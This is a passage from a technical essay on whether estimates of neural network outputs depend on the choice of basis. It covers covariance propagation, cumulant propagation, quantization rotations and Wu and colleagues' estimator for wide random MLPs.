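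McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, on one copy and applied it to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation R between the two copies' activations, the reconstructions recovered 85 to 99 percent of the variance. R appeared to be a uniformly random rotation. One piece of evidence is that its distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries) averaged 31.99, and a random rotation should give about 32.

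That match can't distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the axes. The distance equals √(2 × 512 − 2t), where t is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so t is about 1 and the distance is about 31.97. McCann's distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative. It was 29.6, about as large as for a random rotation. A pure reordering would give 0, and a reordering with random signs would give about 22.6.

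Sweeney's comparisons of larger models support the same conclusion. Models fine-tuned from the same base model keep almost all of their coordinates in place. But one-to-one matching of coordinates between models from separate pretraining runs failed on new data. Only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the coordinates had a match that stayed stable across sets of prompts.

These findings are consistent with those of Elhage and colleagues if training gives a small minority of coordinates extreme values and leaves most features in arbitrary directions. The 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in Elhage's model were 2 to 5 percent of the total, too few to make an overall comparison of two models look like a permutation. This explanation is plausible but untested, and McCann's natural-language evidence covers only models with up to 70 million parameters. The fitted rotations also leave some differences unexplained,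 since the correlation between matching features' activity averaged only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation.

Other recent work concerns privileged directions instead of privileged axes. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that if a fixed linear map reads a feature from the residual stream, the feature must lie along the same direction in every context. This claim is nearly true by definition, because a linear readout w · h depends only on the component of h along w. It also does not select a basis, because the readout directions rotate with the stream and there can be far more of them than the stream has dimensions.

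Guda, also in 2026, organizes the residual stream around the output direction of the token that the model predicts. This direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, although Guda finds the angle striking. The intervention results are more substantial. Scrambling the highest-variance directions that remained after removing the predicted token's direction changed the first generated token for 64 percent of prompts, whereas scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace took about 23 tokens on average to have any visible effect. But a random subspace also carries much less variance, so this comparison does not show that closeness to the prediction explains the difference. The reference direction also changes with every predicted token, so it does not supply a fixed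 basis for an estimator.

### Rotations change rounding error in practice

The best measurements of how much a basis can matter come from quantization, which stores a network's weights or activations in fewer bits to save memory and computation. Like diagonal propagation, it depends on the choice of axes. A simple 4-bit scheme rounds each coordinate to one of 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 times a step size set by the largest coordinate.

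A single outlier can make this scheme much less accurate. For the vector (21, 1, 1, 1), the step size is 3, so the three small coordinates round to 0 and the error has length 1.73. One rotation with entries of ±1/2 turns the vector into (12, 10, 10, 10). The step size is now 1.71, each 10 rounds to 10.29, and the error has length 0.49. Rotating back does not change this length.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used function-preserving rotations to remove outliers from whole language models. Its 4-bit version of LLaMA-2 70B kept 99 percent of the original's zero-shot performance (on tasks without worked examples). *SpinQuant* (2024) tested 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B at 4 bits. The best rotation beat the worst by 13 percentage points of average accuracy, although all 100 versions would compute the same function without rounding.

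Rotations can also be part of training. In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B with and without a learned rotation, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. On a short test passage, the rotation lowered the rounded model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 13.22 to 5.45. Without rounding, both versions scored 4.08. When they also rounded the activations, the rotated LLaMA-2 7B did slightly worse on reasoning tasks than the unrotated one.

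These results show that a function-preserving rotation can greatly affect an approximation that works coordinate by coordinate, but they do not establish which rotation is best for an independence-based estimate. Quantization benefits from coordinates of similar size, while diagonal propagation benefits from uncorrelated ones, and these goals can conflict. In the tilted cloud of the first example, the variances along the original axes are equal, which suits rounding. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes diagonal propagation exact but the variances very unequal.

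### Three meanings of "privileged"

Researchers call a basis privileged for at least three reasons, and a basis can qualify for one without qualifying for the others.

**The function is simple in that basis.** The neuron basis is privileged in this sense because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU can also affect what the coordinates represent. Godfrey and colleagues found that individual neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, matched human concepts more often than rotated combinations of neurons did. When they trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation no longer reduced the number of matches, though this version had far fewer matches even before rotation.

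**The activations have unusual statistics in that basis.** Elhage and colleagues measured this in the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts. A coordinate can have extreme values without a special role in the computation, and their rotated models trained equally well without such outliers.

**The coordinates are statistically independent in that basis.** This is the sense that matters for the presumption of independence, and neither of the others implies it. The inputs to two ReLU neurons can have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, even though the function is as simple as possible in the neurons' basis.

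High kurtosis is just as uninformative about independence. Suppose a residual stream has 1,280 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, and 40 of them have a standard deviation 20 times larger than the rest. The kurtosis across coordinates is then about 83, and diagonal propagation describes the distribution exactly. Now suppose the 40 large coordinates all have correlation 1 with each other. The kurtosis is still far above 3 for most inputs, but diagonal propagation misses all 780 covariances among the large coordinates. If the next layer adds up those 40 coordinates, diagonal propagation underestimates the variance of the sum by a factor of 40.

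## Does tracking means and covariances remove the dependence?

Diagonal propagation depends on the axes because it discards covariances, and rotating the axes changes the size of those covariances. Covariance propagation keeps the whole covariance matrix. If it also computes the effect of each nonlinear function exactly, it gives the same estimate in every linear basis. Many practical versions relax one of these conditions to save time, which makes the estimate depend on the basis again. The estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates if we allow nonlinear ones, such as logarithms.

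### The closest Gaussian is the same in every linear basis

The proof is easiest in Wu's deduction-projection estimation, which alternates exact and simplifying steps. The simplifying step, or projection, replaces each layer's exact result with the closest member of a family of simple distributions, according to some measure of closeness.

For covariance propagation, the family contains every Gaussian on the activation space, and closeness means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from a distribution with density p to a Gaussian with density g is the average of log p(x) − log g(x) over draws from p. Only the log g(x) term depends on the choice of Gaussian, and because it is quadratic in x, its average depends only on the mean and covariance matrix of p. The best Gaussian for p is therefore also the best for any other distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix. One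 such distribution is Gaussian, and its best approximation is itself, so the projection step replaces p with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance matrix.

We can write the activations x in new coordinates, Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. If x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the new coordinates have mean Mμ + c and covariance matrix MΣMᵀ, whether or not the distribution is Gaussian. So we get the same Gaussian, with this new mean and covariance matrix, whether we find the closest Gaussian before or after changing coordinates.

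This carries over from one layer to the next. Suppose a layer computes a function f, and we change its input coordinates by M and its output coordinates by N (leaving out constant shifts, which work the same way). In the new coordinates, the layer computes N f(M⁻¹x). If the Gaussian entering the layer is the old one in new coordinates, M⁻¹ undoes the change, f produces the same distribution as before, and N converts it to the new output coordinates. The closest Gaussian to the result is the old closest Gaussian in the new coordinates, so the same argument applies to each later layer. At the output, we return to the original coordinates and get the original estimate.

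The nonlinear function has to change along with the coordinates. ReLU must act in the neuron basis, so after a rotation Q it becomes Q ReLU(Qᵀx).

Diagonal propagation fits the same framework, but its family contains only Gaussians with uncorrelated coordinates. Rotating most of these Gaussians makes their coordinates correlated, so the closest member of the family in one basis is usually not the closest in another.

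Matching also commutes with matrices that have no inverse, including most weight matrices between layers of different widths, so we get the same result whether we replace the distribution with a Gaussian just after a ReLU or just after the next weight matrix. This helps to justify the method, because activations just after a ReLU can be far from Gaussian, while weighted sums of many activations are often close. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* that with independently drawn weights, the third-order cumulants of such sums shrink like 1/√N in a layer of N neurons.

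### The same answer everywhere can still be wrong

With a Gaussian input and one hidden layer, covariance propagation gives the exact mean and covariance of the output. Errors can appear from the second hidden layer on. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) demonstrates this with a tiny network. Its first neuron outputs 2 if a standard normal input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its second neuron outputs α if the first neuron's output exceeds 3, which never happens. But the first neuron's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with those values exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. Covariance propagation therefore estimates the average output as 0.023α in every linear basis, and the error grows without limit as α increases.

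Cruder methods can be invariant too. Linearization replaces each layer by its tangent at the mean. A linear change of coordinates does not affect its estimates, but they can be inaccurate. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², linearization gives sin(X) a variance of σ², although the true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2 and never exceeds 1/2.

Covariance propagation can nevertheless be very accurate on trained networks. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, tested it on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. In each of 200 trials, they added Gaussian noise to an image and compared the estimates with 75,000 samples. For each of the ten outputs, the sampled variance was on average 0.1 to 0.9 percent higher than the estimate. However, one image with Gaussian noise is a much simpler input distribution than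 a set of images.

### Leaving out some covariances

Tracking covariances for only a list of neuron pairs takes less time than updating the full covariance matrix. For a linear map between layers of m neurons, tracking about m pairs takes time proportional to m², while updating the full matrix by ordinary matrix multiplication takes time proportional to m³. But setting the unlisted covariances to zero can give impossible results.

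Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables, X, Y and Z, which each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the covariance of X and Z is not on the list. Expanding the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance, Cov(X, Z), to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, although the average of a square cannot be negative. Cov(X, Z) must lie between 0.62 and 1, because a covariance matrix cannot have a negative determinant.

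A better guess comes from the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the known values. It makes X and Z independent once Y is known, so that

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.81,

and the estimate becomes 0.42.

Rotating the axes can also remove the problem. Suppose the true value of Cov(X, Z) is 0.81, and we replace X and Z by S = (X + Z)/√2 and D = (X − Z)/√2. The expression becomes (√2S − 2Y)², which does not involve D. S has variance 1.81, and its covariance with Y is 1.273. Tracking only this covariance gives 2 × 1.81 + 4 − 4√2 × 1.273 = 0.42, which is exact. In the original basis, tracking two covariances gave −1.2.

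The basis affects both which facts go on the list and what it means to set the omitted facts to zero. The maximum-entropy guess removes the second effect, because the same facts lead to the same distribution in every linear basis. The first effect remains, because a list of coordinate pairs in one basis usually records different facts from a list of the same length in another.

Filling in the missing covariances can also be difficult. In one example, five variables form a chain and only neighbors have a known covariance, again 0.9. Setting the other covariances to zero gives the alternating sum y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ an impossible variance of −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess, a covariance of 0.9ᵏ for variables k places apart, gives a variance of 1.06. Christiano and colleagues can compute this guess in linear time for chains and trees of variables, but they do not know whether their algorithm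 extends to arbitrary lists.

If the list of tracked covariances includes every pair of coordinates within certain groups and no pair between groups, linear changes of basis within each group do not affect the estimate, but changes that mix the groups generally do.

Residual networks have a natural grouping of this kind, because each layer adds a new vector to the one it receives. An estimator might track the covariances within each vector and ignore those between them. For the one-neuron layer x + ReLU(x) with a standard normal input, the two terms have variances of 1 and 0.341 and a covariance of 0.5. The true variance of the output is 2.341, but ignoring the covariance gives 1.341. Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for these cross-covariances. For connections that skip several layers, they carry the original vector as extra coordinates, so its covariances with later activations remain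 available.

### Approximating the nonlinear step

The second condition is an exact calculation of what ReLU does to the covariance matrix. Wright and colleagues express the covariance of two neurons after an activation function φ as an infinite series. If the inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, then

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here aₖ(i) is the kth derivative of the average of φ(Zᵢ) with respect to the mean of Zᵢ. These numbers are also the coefficients of φ written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. If two standard normal variables have correlation ρ, the kth Hermite polynomial of one has covariance k!ρᵏ with the kth polynomial of the other and zero covariance with the others. So when we expand φ for both neurons and multiply, one term remains for each k. The first term comes from the linear part of φ,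 and the later terms come from its curvature.

For ReLU and inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the first four coefficients are 1/2, 0.399, 0 and −0.399, so the series begins

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

At ρ = 0.5, these terms are 0.1250, 0.0199 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.1453. This agrees with the exact formula for inputs of this kind,

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1]/(2π).

The first term alone is 14 percent too low. Wright and colleagues varied the two means between −5 and 5 and found that the first term was off by at most 0.0203, and four terms by at most 0.0004.

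Wu and colleagues compute variances exactly but keep only the first term for covariances between different neurons, where the later terms matter much less. This combination depends on the basis because a rotation mixes the exact diagonal entries with the approximate off-diagonal ones. Either method would transform correctly under rotation if used for the whole matrix. Keeping only the first term everywhere gives DΣD, where D is the diagonal matrix of the coefficients a₁(i). D is also the average derivative of the layer's nonlinear function, so a rotation Q turns D into QDQᵀ and the result into Q(DΣD)Qᵀ, as it should. Exact values everywhere also rotate correctly.

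For two neurons with ρ = 0.5, the exact variance after ReLU is 0.341. The combined rule estimates the variance of the sum of the two outputs as 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.932, but the true value is 0.972. If we applied the same rule to coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the sum would lie along one of the axes, and its variance would be exact. Nobody would run the method this way, because computing the exact variance of a rotated coordinate requires the covariances that the shortcut is meant to avoid. An implementation would normally return to the neuron basis before every nonlinear step. The estimate then doesn't depend on how the activations are stored, but only because the rule always uses the neurons as its axes.

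In a wide random network, the shortcut usually adds little error. Wu and colleagues find that exact covariances would have only a lower-order effect on the error as the width grows. The error can be larger in particular directions, however. Suppose 256 ReLU neurons have random weights and 256 independent standard normal inputs, scaled so that each neuron's input has variance 1. The correlations between neurons average zero and have a typical size of 1/16. In the variance of the sum of all 256 outputs, the first-order terms mostly cancel, but the second-order terms are all positive and add up to about 20. The shortcut gives a variance of about 87, while the true value is about 108. Random weights in the next layer rarely all have the same sign, but trained weights might.

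### After each neuron or after each layer?

Wu describes another way to avoid the difficult covariance formula, which is to apply ReLU to one neuron at a time and replace the distribution with the closest Gaussian after each one. The layer still computes the same function, but in many small steps.

Consider two jointly Gaussian inputs, Z₁ and Z₂, with covariance C. When only Z₁ goes through the activation function, we can write Z₂ as a multiple of Z₁ plus a part independent of Z₁. Integration by parts then gives

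Cov[φ(Z₁), Z₂] = C × E[φ′(Z₁)].

The closest Gaussian keeps this covariance and leaves the distribution of Z₂ unchanged. Applying φ to Z₂ then multiplies the covariance by E[φ′(Z₂)], so the final value is

C × E[φ′(Z₁)] × E[φ′(Z₂)].

This is the first term of the series, because a₁(i) equals E[φ′(Zᵢ)]. For ReLU with mean 0, variance 1 and ρ = 0.5, the term is 0.5 × ½ × ½ = 0.125. Each neuron's variance is exact, and the order of the neurons doesn't matter. Wu's neuron-by-neuron method and the shortcut of Wu and colleagues therefore give the same covariance matrix.

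Replacing the distribution only after the whole layer gives 0.1453. Both procedures compute each step exactly and then replace the resulting distribution with the closest Gaussian, so the invariance proof applies to each separately. For a given division of the network into steps, the answer is the same in every linear basis, but different divisions can give different answers. Dividing a layer into one neuron at a time depends on the neuron basis. Wu prefers to treat the whole layer at once, partly because the Gaussian approximation gets worse with each additional nonlinear step.

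The same problem affects arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues apply covariance propagation to circuits of additions and multiplications, treating the values as jointly Gaussian at every multiplication. Suppose x is standard normal and we want the average of x⁴, which is 3. If the circuit computes x² and then squares it, the method calculates that x² has mean 1 and variance 2, and correctly returns 1² + 2 = 3. If the circuit instead starts with x and multiplies by x three times, the method estimates the covariance of x³ and x as 1 instead of 3, and returns 1. The two circuits compute the same polynomial from the same input, without any change of basis.

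### Curved coordinates

So far, every change of coordinates has been linear, apart from constant shifts. A nonlinear change can alter the estimate even when we keep all covariances and calculate them exactly. Let Y = e^W, where W is standard normal, and suppose we want to estimate the average of Y³. Y has mean 1.649 and variance 4.671. A Gaussian with this mean m and variance v has a third moment of m³ + 3mv, or 27.6. If we instead track W, the logarithm of Y, the Gaussian description is exact, and the average of Y³ = e^(3W) is e^(9/2), or 90.0. The Gaussian for Y also gives a 22 percent probability to negative values, which Y never takes.

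This difference comes from the family of approximating distributions, because KL divergence stays the same under any smooth invertible change of coordinates. A Gaussian for log Y corresponds to a log-normal distribution for Y, which is skewed and always positive. *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions* (2025) uses the term "reparametrised Gaussian approximation" for any distribution made by passing a Gaussian through a smooth invertible map. Choosing the map is therefore part of choosing the approximation. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) transforms a variable to make its density roughly bell-shaped before matching the mean and covariance.

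The maximum-entropy argument for the Gaussian has the same limitation. For a continuous variable X and a smooth invertible map T, the entropy h changes by

h(T(X)) = h(X) + E[log |det T′(X)|],

where T′ is the matrix of derivatives of T. If T is linear, this matrix is constant, so every distribution gains or loses the same amount of entropy. Fixing the mean and covariance in one linear basis also fixes them in every other. The same candidates therefore compete in every basis and finish in the same order, so the argument always selects the same distribution.

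For a logarithm, the formula becomes h(log Y) = h(Y) − E[log Y]. Because E[log Y] differs between distributions, taking the logarithm can change how the candidates rank by entropy. The set of candidates also changes, because fixing the mean and variance of Y does not fix those of log Y. The set can change even under a map that preserves entropy. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) preserves area and therefore entropy, but the variance of y + x² depends on fourth moments that the original covariance matrix does not contain.

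Entropy alone therefore does not determine whether to use Y or log Y, but we can sometimes choose based on how the quantity arises. For example, a product of many independent positive factors is often close to log-normal, because its logarithm is a sum of many independent terms. Attention layers in transformers also use exponentials, in the softmax operation that turns dot products into weights. Kuang and Lin leave exact moment matching for softmax as an open problem.

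For ReLU outputs, no invertible change of coordinates can make the Gaussian description exact. If a neuron outputs zero on half of its inputs, that one value has probability one half. An invertible map can move this probability to a different value but cannot spread it over several values, while a Gaussian with nonzero variance gives every value a probability of zero.

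## What happens when higher-order correlations are tracked?

Covariance propagation gives the same estimate in every linear basis, but its Gaussian approximation cannot represent skewness or dependence between uncorrelated variables. Representing these requires cumulants of third and higher order, and there are far too many to keep them all. Omitting a whole order is the same approximation in every linear basis, so the estimate becomes basis-dependent when the estimator omits individual entries instead. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues for wide random networks omits some whole orders and some individual entries.

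### What cumulants measure

The partition formula defines joint cumulants, written κ. A partition π splits a set into non-overlapping groups, and the average of a product is a sum over all partitions of its factors:

E[X₁X₂⋯Xₖ] = Σ_π ∏_{S in π} κ(Xᵢ : i in S).

For one, two and three variables this gives

E[X] = κ(X),

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

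Each line contains one new term, so the lines define the cumulants in order. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are covariances. The third-order cumulant is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances do not account for.

A Gaussian's cumulants above second order are all zero. A joint cumulant is also zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero therefore extends the presumption of independence from pairs of variables to larger groups.

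The random signs from earlier are a good test. U and V were uncorrelated with variance 1, but whenever one was nonzero the other was zero. For variables with mean zero, the formula for four factors gives

E[U²V²] = κ(U, U)κ(V, V) + 2κ(U, V)² + κ(U, U, V, V).

The left side is 0 and the first two terms on the right are 1 and 0, so κ(U, U, V, V) is −1. The dependence that the covariance matrix does not capture appears at fourth order.

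### Cumulant propagation, step by step

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits. For a neural network, it works as follows:

1. Choose a highest order K and write down the cumulants of the input up to that order. For independent standard normal inputs, the second-order cumulants form the identity matrix and all others are zero.
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix W, replace each cumulant by a weighted sum of cumulants of the same order. For third order, the new κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦWₖ꜀ κ(xₐ, xᵦ, x꜀) over all a, b and c. This step is exact.
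3. At an activation function, compute the cumulants of the outputs up to order K from those of the inputs, treating all input cumulants above order K as zero.
4. Repeat for each layer. The first-order cumulants of the last layer are the estimated average outputs.

The third step introduces the errors. If the activation function squares its input and the inputs have mean zero, then

κ(X², Y²) = 2κ(X, Y)² + κ(X, X, Y, Y).

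A second-order cumulant of the outputs thus depends on a fourth-order cumulant of the inputs, which covariance propagation does not track. For other polynomials, the formula is a longer sum of products of the same kind. For ReLU, Wu and colleagues use a Hermite series like the one for covariances in the previous section, with extra terms for higher-order cumulants.

Tracking one more order corrects an earlier failure. When a circuit computed x⁴ by starting with a standard normal x and multiplying by x three times, covariance propagation returned 1 instead of 3. With K = 3, the method also knows that κ(x², x, x) = 2. At the next multiplication it calculates

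κ(x³, x) = κ(x², x, x) + κ(x²)κ(x, x) = 2 + 1 = 3,

and returns the correct average. If the circuit continues to x⁶, however, the missing fourth-order cumulants matter, and the method returns 9 instead of 15.

### Leaving out orders or leaving out entries

Cumulants are linear in each variable separately:

κ(aX + bY, Z, …) = aκ(X, Z, …) + bκ(Y, Z, …).

This follows from the partition formula by induction on the order. The average on the left side is linear in each variable. On the right side, each variable appears in exactly one factor of every product, so if all lower-order cumulants are linear in each variable, the products built from them are too. The only other term is the new cumulant, which equals the average minus those products, so it is also linear in each variable.

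If we change coordinates from x to Mx, the new third-order cumulants are weighted sums of only the old third-order cumulants, and the same holds at every order. (Adding a constant vector changes only the means.) So if all cumulants of some order are zero in one basis, they are zero in every linear basis, and setting all cumulants above order K to zero is the same assumption in each. An estimator that makes this assumption and computes the cumulants up to order K exactly gives the same estimate in every linear basis, as long as the activation function is transformed along with the coordinates.

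An instruction about individual entries has no such guarantee, because each entry in the new basis mixes many entries from the old one. For example, the true average of (U + V)⁴ is 4, since U + V = √2S₁. The variance of U + V is 2, so the second-order cumulants contribute 3 × 2² = 12, and the fourth-order cumulants contribute the remaining −8. In the basis of S₁ and S₂, the −8 is 4 times κ(S₁, S₁, S₁, S₁), which equals −2. In the basis of U and V, each coordinate's own fourth-order cumulant contributes −1, and the mixed cumulant κ(U, U, V, V) contributes −6.

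| Fourth-order cumulants kept | Estimate in the basis of S₁ and S₂ | Estimate in the basis of U and V |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 4 |
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Only those of one coordinate with itself | 4 | 10 |

The last row is the fourth-order counterpart of diagonal propagation.

For K of 3 or more, this argument has to replace the one about the closest Gaussian. Marcinkiewicz proved in the 1930s that no probability distribution has a highest nonzero cumulant above second order. A list of cumulants that stops at order 3 or 4 therefore doesn't describe an actual distribution. It can imply impossible results, such as negative probabilities, but it implies the same results in every linear basis.

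The number of cumulants to track grows quickly if they can only be left out a whole order at a time. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,896 variances and covariances, about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants, and about 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants.

A compromise is to keep only a summary of the cumulants of a given order. For the covariance matrix, one such summary is the trace, which is the sum of the variances. Rotations do not change it, because tr(QΣQᵀ) = tr(Σ) for any rotation Q. Any covariance matrix is the sum of a multiple of the identity with the same trace and a traceless remainder, and rotations never mix these two parts. Higher-order cumulants split in a similar way. Keeping one part and dropping another is therefore the same operation in every rotated basis, but not when the basis is stretched.

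### The algorithm for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues built their estimator for multilayer perceptrons of width n with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Given the weights of one such network, it estimates the network's average output over standard normal inputs. It follows the four steps above, with several changes that depend on the basis in different ways.

| Part | What it keeps | Changes of coordinates that leave it unaffected |
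|---|---|---|
| Full tensors | All cumulants up to order K | Every invertible linear map |
| Full trace, for odd K | One number summarizing order K + 1 | Rotations |
| Augmented version | Order K + 1 without its traceless part | Rotations |
| Power cumulants | Separate calculations for cumulants that repeat a neuron | Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons |

Another variant, the factorized algorithm, stores the highest-order cumulants as sums of products of vectors. This saves time without changing the estimate, so it doesn't affect basis dependence.

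**Power cumulants** are the part that uses the neuron basis. They are cumulants of powers of different neurons' outputs, such as κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ). Ordinary cumulants with a repeated neuron follow from them:

κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ) = E[Xᵢ²] − E[Xᵢ]²,

κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2κ(Xᵢ)κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

For K = 2, this amounts to the shortcut from the previous section, with exact variances and approximate covariances.

Repeated neurons need this treatment because their cumulants are much larger. In a random network, the covariance between the inputs of two different neurons typically has size 1/√n, while the variance of one neuron's input does not shrink with n. The Hermite series contains successive powers of this covariance or variance. For two neurons with variance 1 and correlation 1/16, a typical size at width 256, the first term of the ReLU series is 0.0156 and the full covariance is 0.0159. Using only the first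 term therefore gives an error of about 2 percent, which falls as the width grows.

A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so widening the network does not make the truncated series for its variance more accurate. The exact variance after ReLU is 0.341. The first term of the series gives 0.25 and the first two give 0.330, which is still 3 percent too low. Power cumulants square the output before expanding it, which sums the whole series at once.

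Wu and colleagues tested this by removing both the power cumulants and the extra trace. The mean squared error then stopped falling with width, whereas the full algorithm's error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The algorithm uses the extra trace only when K is odd, so for K = 2 and K = 4 the failure comes only from removing the power cumulants.

At K = 2, the weakened version uses the first term for the whole covariance matrix. The previous section showed that this rule transforms correctly under rotation, so removing the reference to neurons made the nonlinear step independent of the basis, but it also made the estimates much worse. Computing every covariance exactly would make the step basis-independent and the estimates accurate, but it would take more computation. The shortcut gets closer to this exact method as the width grows.

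**The full trace** compensates for a different omission. Wu and colleagues proved bounds on the typical size of the cumulants of a layer's inputs, for polynomial activation functions:

| Cumulant | Typical size | Size for n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n | 1/16 |
| Third order | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth order, each neuron appearing an even number of times | 1/n | 1/256 |
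| Other fourth order | 1/n^1.5 | 1/4,096 |

An estimator that stops at third order would drop some fourth-order cumulants that are as large as the third-order ones it keeps. These fourth-order cumulants have the form κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ), and their sum over all i and j is the full trace. The algorithm tracks this sum instead of tens of thousands of entries. For K = 1, the corresponding number is the trace of the covariance matrix.

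### Why random weights favor no basis

One number can replace so many because rotation doesn't change the distribution of the weights that follow it. The joint density of independent, mean-zero Gaussian weights with equal variances depends only on the sum of their squares, which a rotation preserves. A matrix W of such weights therefore has the same distribution as WQ for any fixed rotation Q. (By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, Gaussian weights are the only independent ones with this property.) The random weights thus treat every rotated basis of the activations alike, and only the activation function distinguishes the neurons' axes.

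The K = 1 case illustrates the role of the trace. A neuron in the next layer with weight vector w has input variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the current layer. Averaged over random w, this is (2/n) tr(Σ), so the traceless part of Σ contributes nothing on average. Its contribution for a particular w is small. After the first ReLU layer of a random network, that contribution has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percent of the variance at width 256, and half that at width 1,024.

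The algorithm therefore changes its description twice per layer. Around each weight matrix, it works with the parts that rotations do not mix, which Wu and colleagues call the right level of detail for Gaussian weights. At the activation function, it switches to a description organized by which neurons repeat, then switches back.

Respecting rotations can reduce accuracy. In the earlier layer with two activations of correlation 0.9, a method that keeps only the trace estimates the average of ReLU(X₁ + X₂) as 0.564 at every angle. Diagonal propagation gives estimates from 0.564 to the exact value of 0.778, depending on the angle. Wu and colleagues note that tracking all the individual variances would also be more accurate in their setting, but they use the trace to stay consistent with the general algorithm.

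Unlike diagonal propagation, the trace estimate can also change when neurons are rescaled without changing the network's function. Suppose two independent ReLU outputs each have variance v and the next neuron adds them. The trace estimate multiplies the average variance, v, by the sum of the squared weights, 2, which gives the correct variance of 2v. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, but the average variance becomes 2.5v and the squared weights sum to 1.25. The trace estimate rises to 3.125v, while diagonal propagation still gives 2v. This hardly matters in a random network, where all neurons have similar scales, but training may not keep them similar.

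### Accuracy and running time

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes time proportional to n², so the total time is O(n²/ε²), where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Cumulant propagation has a mean squared error of O(1/nᴷ), so raising K reduces the error. Its slowest step, multiplying the order-K cumulants by the weight matrix, takes time O(nᴷ⁺¹).

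The factorized algorithm reduces this to O(nᴷ) when K is at least 3. For K = 3, it writes the n³ third-order cumulants as a sum of a few times n terms, each a product of three vectors, and multiplies these vectors, rather than the full array, by W. Since K must be a whole number, an error target between two values of K requires the larger value, which can add another factor of n to the running time. The guaranteed running time is therefore O(n/ε²), which is n times faster than sampling.

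Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε² is at most of order 1/n². They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They calculated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network and repeated each test with five sets of random weights.

At width 256, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to over 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling at K = 4. In narrow, deep networks, increasing K sometimes made the estimates worse.

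These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the algorithm is often slower than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the slowness to code that nobody has seriously optimized. The loss of accuracy with depth is a more basic limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, while the error of sampling does not increase with depth.

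A later contest confirmed that depth is a serious obstacle. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited entrants to improve on the algorithms for random networks, and the first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32. jamesrahenry's *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that one entrant found the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. When another entrant supplied exact cumulants for the final step, the estimates improved up to fourth order and then got worse. The best published entries relied mainly on sampling or on carefully chosen sets of inputs, although the highest scorers did not publish their methods.

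### Rare outputs

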